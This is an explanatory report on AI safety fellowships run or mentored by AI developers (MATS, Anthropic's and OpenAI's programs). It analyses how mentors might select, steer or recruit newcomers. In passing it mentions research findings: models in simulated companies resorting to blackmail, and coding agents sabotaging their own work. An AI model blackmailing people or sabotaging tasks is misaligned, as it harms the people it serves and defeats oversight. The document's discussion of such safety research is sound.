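# Fellowships and Residencies Mentored by AI Developers and Their Influence on Early-Career Safety Researchers

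## What the programs are and what influence would mean

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people enter the field through a fellowship or residency, a placement of a few months in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced mentor, usually with a stipend and a budget for experiments. Many of the mentors work for developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers run some of these programs themselves, and their staff also mentor in programs run by separate organizations, alongside their regular jobs. In both cases, a developer's employees help choose what the newcomer works on, comment on the results every week, and may write the reference that leads to the newcomer's first job in the field.

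### One fellow's path

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London. *The serious people are in War Mode* is a long account of the program by a fellow who attended from January to March 2026. The fellow had no PhD or formal research experience and had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that AI models run on.

Applicants to MATS apply to one or more streams, each a group of fellows under one mentor or team of mentors. This fellow joined Team Shard, whose mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Developer staff can have influence even before the program starts, because mentors describe the fellows they want. In MATS's *Google DeepMind*, the company's researchers describe the stream they run and ask for people who "want to dedicate their careers to making transformative AI go well".

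Team Shard then spent about five of its twelve weeks on small trial experiments to choose a project, and the two mentors encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas. The fellow thought this was unusual because most other teams seemed to look at one or two projects for at most two weeks before starting work.

Every Thursday the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results with the mentors and plan the next week. The fellow described Thursday as "where experiments went to die and then be reborn again". The mentors also pushed them to work faster and be more ambitious. These meetings were the program's most frequent decision point, and at each one the two mentors, both developer employees, helped decide which results to pursue for another week. MATS funded the experiments, so requests for more money went to the nonprofit rather than to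 the mentors' employers.

According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nina Panickssery joined the summer 2023 cohort under Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, and as a result published a paper on steering a language model by altering its internal activity as it runs. She now works at Anthropic.

The last step is the job search. The 2026 fellow advises newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main program, because spending those hours on the project earns a good reference from the mentor, which is worth more to someone with a thin CV than any number of applications. The time to look for work is during the extension. MATS reports that about three quarters of fellows receive this further 6 to 12 months of funding. If the fellow then applies to the mentor's own company, the reference comes from a colleague of the people who are hiring.

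### Two arrangements and their neighbors

In a developer-run program, the developer supplies both the money and the mentors. Anthropic runs the largest documented example, the Anthropic Fellows Program, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Its mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it. The research questions should be "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities". OpenAI set up a similar program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, with OpenAI mentors and desks at Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley (OpenAI, 2026).

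In an independent program, a separate body admits and pays the fellows, and developer staff are some of the mentors. MATS draws mentors from the three big developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and research groups such as Redwood and METR. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists Google DeepMind researchers among the mentors of a nine-week program in London.

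The separation is real for money and daily management, since MATS gives each fellow a research manager who has no tie to the mentor's company, but it is much weaker for the choice of problem. MATS's *Anthropic* says that in that company's stream, Anthropic staff pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying them out and submit their preferences, and from the second week the main mentor of each project is whoever pitched it. Fellows may pitch as well. In the Google DeepMind stream, the mentors circulate a list of proposals, fellows rank them, and the mentors form teams to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Both procedures resemble the one in Anthropic's own program. Anthropic also lists three mentors from its MATS stream, Ethan Perez, Samuel Marks and Sara Price, as potential mentors for its in-house residency.

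Neither arrangement is ordinary employment. Anthropic told applicants to its first cohort that they would not officially be its employees, and a 2025 job description named a "third-party talent partner" as the employer. Interns, by contrast, work inside the company. Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form*, for example, is only for enrolled students, who would do research in person in London. A grant gives a researcher money but no supervisor. Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million to researchers worldwide on roughly those terms in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

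Google DeepMind's closest program of its own falls between these categories. The company's *We work to make AI more accessible to the next generation* describes postdoctoral fellowships at seven British universities. Fellows can have a senior company researcher as a mentor, but the company does not direct their research, and the subject is AI and computer science in general. Google DeepMind staff reach new safety researchers mostly by mentoring in programs run by others.

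### A short timeline

- November 2021: Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, backed the first MATS program, two months in which students researched alignment problems under a mentor. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) The date comes from the grant that Open Philanthropy made for the second cohort.
- December 2024: Anthropic announced its fellows program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people over six months, a launch that Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* dates to that month. The first fellows were due to start in March 2025.
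- April 2026: OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, for a first cohort from September 2026 to February 2027.
- Autumn 2026: MATS held its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year. Anthropic opened its residency to professors, founders and senior engineers, who will work on problems that its researchers outline.

MATS had run for three years before the first of these developer-run programs began. Anthropic started its own because it believed the field needed more researchers and because about a dozen projects with outside collaborators had gone well the previous year.

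### Why newcomers need compute, models and mentors

Most of the research in these programs is experimental. To test whether a monitoring method catches a lying model, a researcher runs the model on many test cases, changes something, and runs it again. Many projects also train altered copies of a model. A common example is a "model organism", which researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study how it arises. All this takes compute, meaning time on specialized chips, which researchers rent by the hour or pay for by the query.

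Before the program, the 2026 MATS fellow assumed that an ordinary salary would cover the experiments, but afterward thought this was largely impossible. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week at the time. The fellow and a teammate asked for about $3,000 more, and a few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning (repeated trial and reward) spent $40,000 or more in three months. Much of the money goes to early experiments that don't appear in the finished paper. Whoever sets the compute budget therefore also limits how many failed experiments a beginner can run.

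Money does not always buy access to models. Anyone can pay to send text to a released model and read the reply. Researchers can also inspect and alter an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are free to download. Developers usually let outsiders use their strongest models only by sending text and reading replies, and only after release. Only the company's staff and the people they let in can study what goes on inside those models.

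Fellows do not automatically get access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for the public interface but no internal access. Anthropic's advertisement for a fellowship for philosophers, economists and lawyers, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers internal evaluation tools. What a fellow can study depends more on the terms of the particular program than on which company runs it. Fellows occasionally widen access for everybody else. For example, Anthropic's fellows published an open-source tool for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer.

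Mentors are scarce because few people have done this research for long, and most of them have demanding jobs. Team Shard's mentors were usually unavailable between weekly meetings, though they sometimes had time for written questions. One fellow thought the mentors enjoyed working with new people and benefited from research they had no time to do themselves.

Places are correspondingly few. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites estimates that the selective full-time programs accept 3 to 10% of applicants, and that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000, or about 30 people. Such low rates put a newcomer with one offer in a weak position to turn it down over the choice of topic. They do not by themselves prove that mentors are the bottleneck, since a shortage of money or desks would produce the same figures.

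### Selection, steering and recruitment

"Influence" can mean at least three things here. A selection effect is agreement between fellows and mentors that existed before the program, because like-minded people applied and were accepted. Steering is a change in a fellow's topics, views or career that the program caused. Recruitment is a developer's use of the program to find, test and hire staff.

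In a hypothetical case, a software engineer named Lena spends four months as a fellow under a mentor from an AI developer, publishes a paper on catching AI coding agents that sabotage their own work, and then joins the mentor's team.

Perhaps Lena had read about this problem for a year, applied to the program because these mentors worked on it, and would have written much the same paper anywhere. Perhaps she had also already planned to apply to the company. That would be selection, because the program would have changed little except the timing.

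Or perhaps she arrived wanting to work on how several AI systems might bargain with one another. No mentor proposed a project on that, so she took the closest one available. Over sixteen weekly meetings she learned to prefer questions that yield a result by the next meeting, and by the end she sincerely thought sabotage was the more important problem. In this case the program influenced her choice of topic, and the field of bargaining research lost a researcher.

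In a third version, Lena has no strong opinion about topics before or after the program. She picks the sabotage project because that team is hiring, and her mentor treats the four months as a long job interview. The developer recruits her, but her research taste, meaning her judgment of which questions are worth pursuing and which approaches are likely to work, doesn't change.

In all three versions, the paper has the same title and author list, and her CV names the same employer. Real cases will also mix them. Hiring a fellow who would have joined the company anyway is only recruitment, but hiring one whom the program drew away from a university career is also steering. Steering is not bad in itself. Beginners come to a mentor partly to have their judgment corrected, and a fellow who drops a hopeless idea in week three has benefited.

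The three Lenas differ in what each would have done without the program. Suppose that 60 of 100 fellows are working on their mentor's topic two years later. If 50 of them would be working on it anyway, the program changed what 10 people work on. If only 10 would be, it changed what 50 work on. The count is 60 in both cases, so it doesn't measure the program's influence.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

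Program documents show who may propose a project, who pays and what access fellows get, but not how often fellows turn down a mentor's proposal or persuade the mentor to accept a different one. Financial accounts and admissions figures show how many places there are, how many of them developer staff supervise, and who bears the cost. These figures don't measure influence, because a program could depend heavily on developer mentors without steering any of its fellows.

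Project lists come closer to the research itself. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 post by Garg, collects projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programs and sorts them by theme. Such a count shows what mentors offer. A theme could dominate because of who employs the mentors, because applicants prefer it, or because it suits a three-month project.

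Surveys and interviews are the only direct source on how fellows think their judgment changed. The 2026 MATS fellow left with a far stronger sense that very powerful AI is coming. But the fellow had spent those months with two mentors, other fellows and visiting speakers, and in staged AI crisis exercises, while AI itself kept advancing. Neither the fellow nor a survey researcher can know which of these caused the change.

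Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time, which is good evidence of recruitment but doesn't show what those fellows would have done otherwise. Researchers could investigate this by comparing applicants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed, and following both groups for several years, but they would need records on the rejected applicants. Some studies of mentoring in other sciences have a similar comparison group, and they can show that mentors can affect careers and by how much. However, most of their subjects spent years with a mentor at a university, while a fellow at Anthropic or MATS spends a few months.

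## How a mentor's employer could shape a newcomer's work in theory

Without anyone at the company giving an order, a developer could shape what a fellow works on through the list of projects on offer, the mentor's unwritten judgment, the compute and models the fellow depends on, the hope of a job, or the people in the office. Each would leave different evidence, and none of it would look quite the same as if like-minded people had simply found one another.

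### The list of projects on offer

Most fellows start from proposals that mentors wrote. Mentors tend to propose problems they know well, their own team would like solved, and a beginner can finish in a few months. A topic can therefore be left out without anyone rejecting it. Lena, the hypothetical engineer, found no proposal on bargaining between AI systems. She could have pitched one herself, but she would have had to do it in her first week, to people who knew far more than she did.

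This influence covers only a few months of work at first, but it can last longer. Anthropic wanted every fellow in its first cohort to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. For a newcomer, that paper is most of her record. Her next employer may hire her because of the paper's topic, and her next project may reuse her existing code. After two years, she may be a specialist in a topic she picked from a list.

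If the list has this effect, fellows who arrive with the same interests but see different lists should end up on different topics, and changing the list after admission should change what the cohort works on. If the agreement is purely a selection effect, the projects should be predictable from the application essays, and a late change to the list would mostly produce complaints and counterproposals. But mentors advertise their interests before anyone applies, so the essays can make steering look like selection. Lena, for example, may leave bargaining out of her application because the mentor studies sabotage.

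### Apprenticeship

Fellows also learn how to judge research, and much of this is tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody writes down. In a 2001 study of physicists' attempts to repeat a difficult measurement on sapphire, the sociologist Harry Collins credits the idea of tacit knowledge to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* (2024) reprints the best-known passage, from Polanyi's book *Personal Knowledge*, which says that an apprentice who watches and copies a master absorbs the rules of the craft, even those the master follows unknowingly. Polanyi thought this worked only if the apprentice imitated the master somewhat uncritically, and wrote that "to learn by example is to submit to authority".

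Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories at length about the lasers they had built or were trying to build. A laser suits this kind of study because it either works or it doesn't, so one can tell whether a laboratory has learned to build one. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

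Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives one reason why lasers built from a circuit diagram didn't fire. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, which the diagram didn't show. People put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. In AI safety research, the equivalent might be a sense of when a surprising result is just a bug, or of how many transcripts to read by hand before trusting an average. A fellow gets this sense from weekly comments on her own results.

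Apprentices can pick up useless rules in the same way. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and led them to believe that they had to machine the metal very precisely. One group found this impossibly hard. Another British group shaped the electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. The source laboratories did not know which of their own habits mattered, and a mentor at a developer may not either. Such a mentor might believe, for instance, that good safety research always ends in an experiment on a current model, and the fellow would absorb this belief along with the useful ones. It is much harder to show that a mentor is wrong about a whole research topic than to show that the electrode rule was unnecessary,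 because the evidence may take years to arrive.

If apprenticeship shapes taste, fellows who share a mentor should come to share habits that they lacked on arrival and that appear in none of the mentor's papers, and these habits should be stronger in fellows who had more contact with the mentor. If selection alone explains the habits, they would already be visible in work samples from before the program, and applicants with the same interests whom the mentor turned down would develop them just as fast. Asking fellows where their habits came from is a poor substitute for either comparison. Collins argued that people cannot reliably report the sources of their tacit knowledge, and quoted a physicist who thought that many colleagues forget within six months who suggested an idea to them.

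### Compute and model access

Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over four months. This is enough to change what a beginner can attempt. Per week, it is about three and a half times what MATS budgeted.

A fellow with a large compute allowance designs her first project around it. She learns methods that need a lot of compute, and she may lose interest in questions she could answer with pen and paper. When the program ends, so does the funding, and only a few employers, including her mentor's company, can pay for her to continue the same work.

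Access to models could have the same effect if a fellow builds her work on something that only the developer has. This effect is probably weak for most Anthropic fellows. In an advertisement for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic told applicants that they would "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public interfaces. A fellow can continue such work at a university if someone there pays for it.

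A large budget would favor the mentor's agenda if mentors had to approve extra spending and approved it more readily for projects close to their own. The budget alone does not, since Lena could spend $60,000 on bargaining experiments. If budgets shape what fellows study, with or without this approval rule, fellows with the same interests but different budgets should choose different questions, and many should drop an expensive topic soon after losing the funds. If selection explains everything, budget size should have little effect on topics, and a fellow who lost the money would look for a cheaper way to study the same thing.

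### References and job prospects

A short placement can serve as a job interview. *Finding an apprenticeship*, a study of how young people get training contracts with companies, distinguishes two kinds of internship. In an orientation internship, a student spends a few days at a company to see what the work is like. In a selection internship, the company observes shortlisted applicants for three days to a week before offering anyone a contract. All but one of the students and recruiters in the study described the selection internship as a condition of getting a contract.

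A fellowship can serve the same purpose, although it lasts much longer and usually ends in public research. Anthropic told applicants that it did not guarantee job offers, but that strong performance "may indicate that a Fellow would be a good fit here". It also listed interest in working there full-time as one sign that someone would suit the program. The fellow is evaluating the company too. *Do I Really Want to Work*, a study of internships, describes interns who work for an employer while gathering information about whether to stay.

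Economists call this motive a career concern. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modeled a worker whose ability employers can judge only from performance. This gives the worker a reason to make today's performance look better through actions employers cannot see, such as working harder. The worker cares about the return to a reputation and the firm cares about its profits, and the two may be only weakly related. Holmström concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how well these interests line up. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results were qualitatively the same.

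For a fellow, the hidden action may be to drop a risky question in week three because it might leave her with nothing to show in week sixteen. The pressure to have something to show favors quick, visible results on any topic, and it would exist even in a program with no developer employees. Pressure toward the mentor's own agenda also arises only if the mentor's opinion counts for more in hiring than the public record does and the mentor prefers people who worked on that agenda.

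#### A small model

Suppose that Lena can choose between project A, her mentor's proposal on sabotage, and project B, her own idea about bargaining. Each has some value to her apart from any job: how interesting it is, how much she would learn, how much good she thinks it would do. Call these values uA and uB, in dollars. Let pA and pB be her chances of a job offer from the mentor's company after each project, and let V be how much more she values that job than her next-best option. Project A is then worth uA + pA × V to her, and project B is worth uB + pB × V. She chooses B only if

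uB − uA > (pA − pB) × V

Suppose, for illustration, that pA = 0.35, pB = 0.25 and V = $300,000. The right-hand side is then 0.10 × $300,000 = $30,000, so her own idea must be worth $30,000 more to her than the mentor's. That is almost eight weeks of Anthropic's $3,850 weekly stipend. The 0.25 and the $300,000 are invented. The 0.35 is close to the share of past fellows who joined Anthropic, but that share is an average over all projects, so it doesn't estimate pA.

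Suppose 100 fellows have values of uB − uA spread evenly between −$100,000 and +$100,000. With no difference in job prospects, 50 would choose B. With the $30,000 hurdle, 35 would, so job prospects change the choice of 15 fellows. If preferences were ten times stronger, spread evenly between −$1 million and +$1 million, the same hurdle would change only one or two choices. Job prospects therefore matter most for fellows who don't feel strongly about either project, which is probably true of many newcomers.

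V also depends on the fellow's other options. In a field experiment, Baert sent 1,248 fictitious résumés to real job openings and found that internship experience raised the chance of an interview invitation by 12.6%. If a fellowship improves outside options in the same way, it lowers V even as it brings the fellow closer to the developer. The hurdle falls to $10,000 at V = $100,000, and to zero for a fellow who would turn the job down anyway.

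Lena's decision depends on what she believes pA and pB are. Even if her mentor would happily hire someone for a good bargaining paper, she will still lean toward writing about sabotage if she assumes otherwise. The mentor might help by telling her, though a fellow who wants the job has reason to wonder whether the mentor means it.

#### Could the pressure run the other way?

Safety teams exist partly to find out how their company's models fail. A fellow who breaks a safeguard that her mentor's colleagues built has shown the skill they need, and they may prefer her to someone who competently finished an assigned project. If this makes pB 0.35 and pA 0.25, the mentor's project has to be worth $30,000 more to her before she chooses it, so hoping for a job gives her a reason to move away from the mentor's agenda.

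There is some reason to take this seriously. Anthropic said when it announced the program that diverse perspectives are important for developing safe AI. It also advertises the program with a project in which fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. Awkward results therefore don't stop the company from promoting a project. But this is weak evidence that pB is higher than pA, because finding such flaws may be the mentor's agenda, in which case the blackmail study counts as project A.

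The sign of pA − pB could also depend on which topic B is. A team might be delighted by a paper that finds a flaw it can fix, but much less keen to hire someone whose paper argues that the company should stop training larger models. Finding out whether pA is higher than pB would take offer rates by topic for fellows of similar ability, and Anthropic's published rate covers all its fellows together.

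#### Does the hope of a job change behavior?

*The Role of Career and Wage Incentives in Labor Productivity* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes an experiment that separates how incentives affect who takes a job from how they affect the work people do once hired. A nongovernmental organization in Malawi needed interviewers for a census. The researchers randomly offered some recent school graduates an internship with the prospect of a long-term job and a recommendation letter, and offered others a single short job with a wage and a bonus. After training, they also gave a random half of each group the other group's incentives, without advance notice.

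This produced two groups with identical incentives who had signed up for different reasons. The people attracted by the career prospects did better work, measured by interviews per day and the share of errors. Adding career prospects for people who had come for the wage did little for their productivity, so the prospects mainly affected who signed up.

That favors selection, but it applies only partly to fellowships. Census interviewers cannot choose what to ask, so the experiment did not test choice of topic. Everyone drawn by the career prospects also kept them throughout, so Kim and colleagues could not observe how such people behave when no job is at stake. Fellows who apply to a program that asks for interest in a full-time role most resemble that group. A program could adapt the design by telling a random half of its fellows, after they arrive, that their mentor will have no say in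 hiring.

Without such an experiment, one could compare fellows within the same stream. If job prospects influence which topics fellows choose, those who want to work for the company should choose the mentor's topic more often than equally interested colleagues who have a university post waiting for them. That gap should shrink during a hiring freeze. If selection alone explains their choices, neither a university post nor a freeze should make any difference.

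Timing also helps. In *A diary study of the impression management strategies*, McGowan and Sekaja (2022) used diaries and interviews from 14 psychology interns in South Africa and found that conformity was one of eight strategies the interns used to make a good impression. Their review of earlier work distinguishes compliance, where people go along with an opinion they don't hold, from private acceptance, where they come to think that others know better. Compliance should fade once there is no job to win. The table shows the expected pattern of interest in the mentor's topic among fellows who end up working elsewhere.

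| Why the fellow works on the mentor's topic | Interest before the program | Interest during it | Interest two years later, at another employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already shared the mentor's view (selection) | High | High | High |
| Came to share it (private acceptance) | Low | High | High |
| Went along to get a job (compliance) | Low | High | Low |

Fellows the company hires are less informative, because the topic is now their job. A fellow who leaves a topic may be leaving because they lost the compute for it, which looks the same as compliance.

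Mentors can't easily spot compliance themselves. People who agree with everything arouse suspicion, and McGowan and Sekaja describe a known way to avoid it, which is to disagree about small things and agree about important ones. Lena might argue with her mentor every week about how to read a graph but never question the research topic.

### A shared workplace and social circle

Anthropic offers its fellows shared workspaces in Berkeley and London, which mentors visit. Constellation runs the Berkeley workspace and also manages the applications and interviews. In these offices, fellows hear which results people are excited about and notice which topics people avoid. A newcomer who has just moved to the city and knows nobody outside the field may get most of her sense of what is normal from the same small group.

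The program also accepts remote fellows, who can be compared with those in the office. If the office matters, fellows who work there should drift more than remote fellows toward the interests of people at nearby desks, including people with other mentors. If selection alone explained fellows' interests, those who started with the same interests would develop alike wherever they worked. However, people willing to relocate may already be more committed to the field, so a clean test would require a program to assign desks at random.

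A shared office could also widen a fellow's interests. Collins draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that close ties tend to lead back to the same small group, while ideas travel between distant groups through weak ties, such as acquaintances. A workspace that mixes several programs gives fellows many acquaintances with different agendas, but fellows may not learn from them. In the laser study, most of the British laboratories learned from one large government laboratory and very little from one another. Even after Collins told them who else was working on the laser, they made no new contacts. He attributed this mainly to competition. Smaller laboratories feared that others would take their ideas, whereas the large one was far enough ahead to help everybody. Fellows who share an office but compete for the same few jobs might likewise share little with one another and learn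 mostly from their mentors.

### When deference is a good idea

This influence can be good for the fellow. Meek's *Learning to See* builds on Polanyi to argue that all human knowing relies on authority. A beginner can't check a mentor's advice before following it because she hasn't yet learned how. The laser builders who went to see a working machine also relied on authority, and they succeeded in building lasers. Mentors at developers may also have seen failures in unreleased models that outsiders won't hear about for months, so their employer can be part of the reason their advice is worth following. On this view, a fellow who gives up her own idea for her mentor's learns faster and works on a better problem.

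Newcomers could benefit greatly from deferring to mentors about which problem to work on. Suppose that newcomers choosing alone pick a worthwhile problem one time in five, and mentors do so one time in two. If 40 fellows choose for themselves, about 8 will work on a worthwhile problem. If they all defer, on average 20 will, so deferring is clearly the better choice for any one fellow.

Deferring to mentors leaves the field with fewer independent guesses. If the 40 fellows defer to five mentors who judge independently, there is about a 3% chance that all five are wrong and every fellow is wasting her time. If the 40 newcomers judged independently instead, the chance that all of them were wrong would be about 1 in 7,500. Five mentors at one company may not judge independently, however. If they share the same mistaken assumption about which risks matter, the chance that they are all wrong could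 approach one in two. So a fellow can be right to trust her mentor even if the field would be better off with some of her colleagues trusting other mentors.

Better judgment should also be useful outside the mentor's area, so a test there could distinguish it from mere agreement with the mentor. Researchers could show former fellows, and applicants who narrowly missed a place, the plans of unpublished experiments on topics the fellows' mentors never worked on, and ask both groups to predict which ones succeeded. The fellows should predict more accurately if they had learned to choose problems well, but not if they had only learned what their mentor liked.

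## What the documents of developer-run programs show

Developers set many of the conditions for this kind of influence before a fellow arrives, and they publish some of them in announcements and job descriptions. Companies write these documents to attract applicants, so they are good evidence of a program's rules but not of what it is like to work under them. The most informative passages are those that might deter some applicants and those written for other readers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic advertised for a manager to run its fellows program, and the advertisement describes a lot of work that fellows never see.

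### From a six-month pilot to a four-month program

Anthropic designed its pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. It cited the shortage of researchers and said that supporting newcomers could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". It did not list hiring as a reason, but from the start it expected fellows to advance its own research as well as to learn.

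By mid-2025, Anthropic had split the six months into two parts. Fellows joined for about two months at $2,100 a week and could stay for another four, "based on how well the collaboration is going". The cohort that started in mid to late October would learn in mid-December who could stay. A fellow who had quit a job to take part could therefore lose both the stipend and the project after about eight weeks if she was not working well with Anthropic's staff. If needing something to show makes fellows drop risky questions, this schedule meant they faced that pressure months earlier.

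The 2026 version removed that early decision by offering four months from the outset, with a possible extension. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, compared with $54,600 for a full six months at the old rate. With about $60,000 for compute, each fellow costs Anthropic roughly $125,000, before benefits and the mentors' time. The longer guarantee should make it easier to disagree with a mentor in the second month, although toward the end the possible extension restores some of the old incentive to avoid disagreement.

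Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company does not sponsor visas for them. It does not require a PhD or published papers.

### How a fellow gets a project

Anthropic published a detailed timetable for the October 2025 cohort. Applicants sent in references, then took a 90-minute coding test in Python and a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Those who got through had a 15-minute discussion of research ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science, one of the company's safety research groups, and spent five hours on a research project at home. Anthropic aimed to make all its offers by early October and gave people a week to reply, or longer if they asked. Fellows found a mentor only after the program began, through sessions in the first week where they discussed projects.

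Fellows accepted a place before they saw the list of projects. They knew the broad areas, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and Anthropic's advertisement linked to examples of suitable work. But someone with a particular question in mind had to commit without knowing whether any mentor would be interested in it. This order also makes it somewhat easier to tell whether the program steered fellows toward certain topics or selected people who already wanted to study them. If Anthropic kept the application essays, a researcher could compare what fellows wanted to study before they saw the projects with what they studied afterward.

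The formal tests don't seem to have screened strongly for agreement with the mentors. They tested coding at length and included a fifteen-minute conversation about research ideas, though reviewers may also have learned about applicants' views from the essays and the take-home project. Most of the agreement that existed before the program probably came from who chose to apply.

Anthropic's staff had also worked on the list before any fellow saw it. Anthropic advertised for a program manager to collect proposals from its researchers, get feedback on them, coordinate the choice of the best ones, and match fellows to projects and mentors by skills and interests. This selection probably spares beginners some bad projects, but it also means that a question nobody at the company found promising would reach the program only if a fellow brought it.

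On paper, the same manager, not the mentor, was to track and approve spending on compute. This matters because mentors might more readily fund work close to their own. However, a manager with no strong view on an experiment would presumably ask the mentor whether it was worth the cost.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic described the fellows' subjects as some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions", and mentors still pitch these subjects. Compared with an ordinary junior employee, fellows gain a choice among several bosses and problems, and some say in how the chosen problem develops.

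Model access also limits what fellows can study. Safety fellows work mostly with open-weight models and public interfaces, so they cannot easily investigate how a flaw arose during the training of Anthropic's latest model, no matter who proposes the question. They can build a smaller model with a similar flaw and study that instead. The restriction helps the field in one way, because outsiders with enough money can repeat the experiment.

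### What Anthropic has written about hiring

Anthropic's advertisements openly link the program to recruitment. In the 2026 version, Anthropic asked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic" and, directly below, warned that it did not guarantee offers. The mid-2025 version included both statements, along with a remark that outside collaborations had given Anthropic's teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". In 2026, Anthropic replaced that remark with the share of past fellows who had received offers.

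Anthropic included an interest in working there in its list of qualifications, though it encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every one. Still, the item gives applicants who intend to return to a university a reason not to say so. It may also discourage people who think nobody should work for a company that trains frontier models. If so, the program will contain few of them, and a survey of fellows could find favorable views of developers that the four-month program did not cause.

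Anthropic was more direct in its advertisement for a program manager. It listed some duties under the heading "Recruiting & Talent Pipeline" and said the manager would work with the company's recruiters to place successful fellows in full-time jobs "at Anthropic and other safety research organizations". It also told candidates that the fellows program and similar collaborations had recently produced most of its research papers and most of the new hires on its Alignment Science team. The advertisement is stronger evidence of the program's purpose than a sentence aimed at prospective fellows, because people applying to manage a program want to know what it is for. It shows that recruitment was part of the manager's job by 2025 and that Anthropic planned to help some fellows get jobs elsewhere.

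The claim about papers suggests a purpose besides recruitment. If collaborations with outsiders produce most of a team's papers, the team relies on fellows for its research and would have a reason to run the program even if it never hired any of them. This gives fellows as a group some leverage over what they work on, though an individual fellow has much less because so many people apply for each place.

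Former fellows can become mentors themselves. Nina Panickssery, who entered the field as a MATS fellow under an Anthropic researcher, is on the 2026 list of potential mentors alongside Jan Leike and Ethan Perez. If mentors do pass on their research taste, some of the fellows she supervises will pick up taste that she learned from her own mentor.

### From one track to five

The program began with only safety research. Anthropic then added a security track, with applications due in January 2026. Anthropic wanted these fellows to help defenders use AI to protect code and infrastructure, and valued experience in finding software vulnerabilities. The security track had its own five potential mentors but the same pay, compute allowance and wording about full-time jobs. Applicants had to pick one of the two programs.

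By September there were five tracks. USC Viterbi (2026), the careers office of an engineering school in Los Angeles, listed them for the cohort starting in January 2027:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- the Anthropic Institute, for economics and policy

The track names don't show how much of the new work concerns safety. Work on systems and performance makes models faster and cheaper to train and run. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at writing code, and to make them more honest or less likely to help with an attack. A fellow on either track could spend four months on a safety problem, or on work that mainly makes Anthropic's next model more capable. The mentors' project proposals would show which is more common.

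A safety program could reasonably want such people, since safety researchers need good engineers to run large experiments, and some proposed safety methods are forms of reinforcement learning. But the additions also fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic found a good way to try people out and extended it to other teams that were hiring, and the two explanations may both be true. The separate names at least let applicants see what they are applying for.

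Because of the expansion, figures from 2027 onward will be of little use for studying the program's influence on safety research unless Anthropic reports them by track. Suppose a future cohort has 50 safety fellows and 50 fellows on the two engineering tracks, and Anthropic hires 10 from the first group and 30 from the second. The combined conversion rate would be 40%, but the rate for safety fellows would be only 20%.

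### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI's program opened on September 14, 2026 and runs until February 5, 2027, so its first fellows have not finished. Its priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable ways to reduce risk, privacy-preserving methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. OpenAI wanted "empirically grounded" work and required each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The list is broader than the research areas in Anthropic's safety track because it includes ethics and privacy, but a purely theoretical project would be harder to fit in because of the empirical requirement.

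Scholars World, a scholarship website, reposted more detailed terms from the application form. It listed a stipend of $3,850 a week and a compute allowance of up to about $15,000 a month, both the same as Anthropic's. It also named sixteen potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including Micah Carroll, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also offered help with visas.

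According to the same repost, the last stage of selection was a live interview with one or more potential mentors. OpenAI mentors could therefore assess an applicant before the company offered her a place, whereas Anthropic's October 2025 cohort met possible mentors after accepting. Meeting early helps both sides avoid a bad match, but it also lets mentors pick people who already agree with them. Agreement between OpenAI's fellows and their mentors would therefore be weaker evidence of steering.

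In the repost, a good candidate for OpenAI's program is "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research". Anthropic used almost exactly these words but added the clause about wanting a job at the company, which the repost lacks. OpenAI may prefer not to advertise the connection between the program and a job, and it can hire fellows either way.

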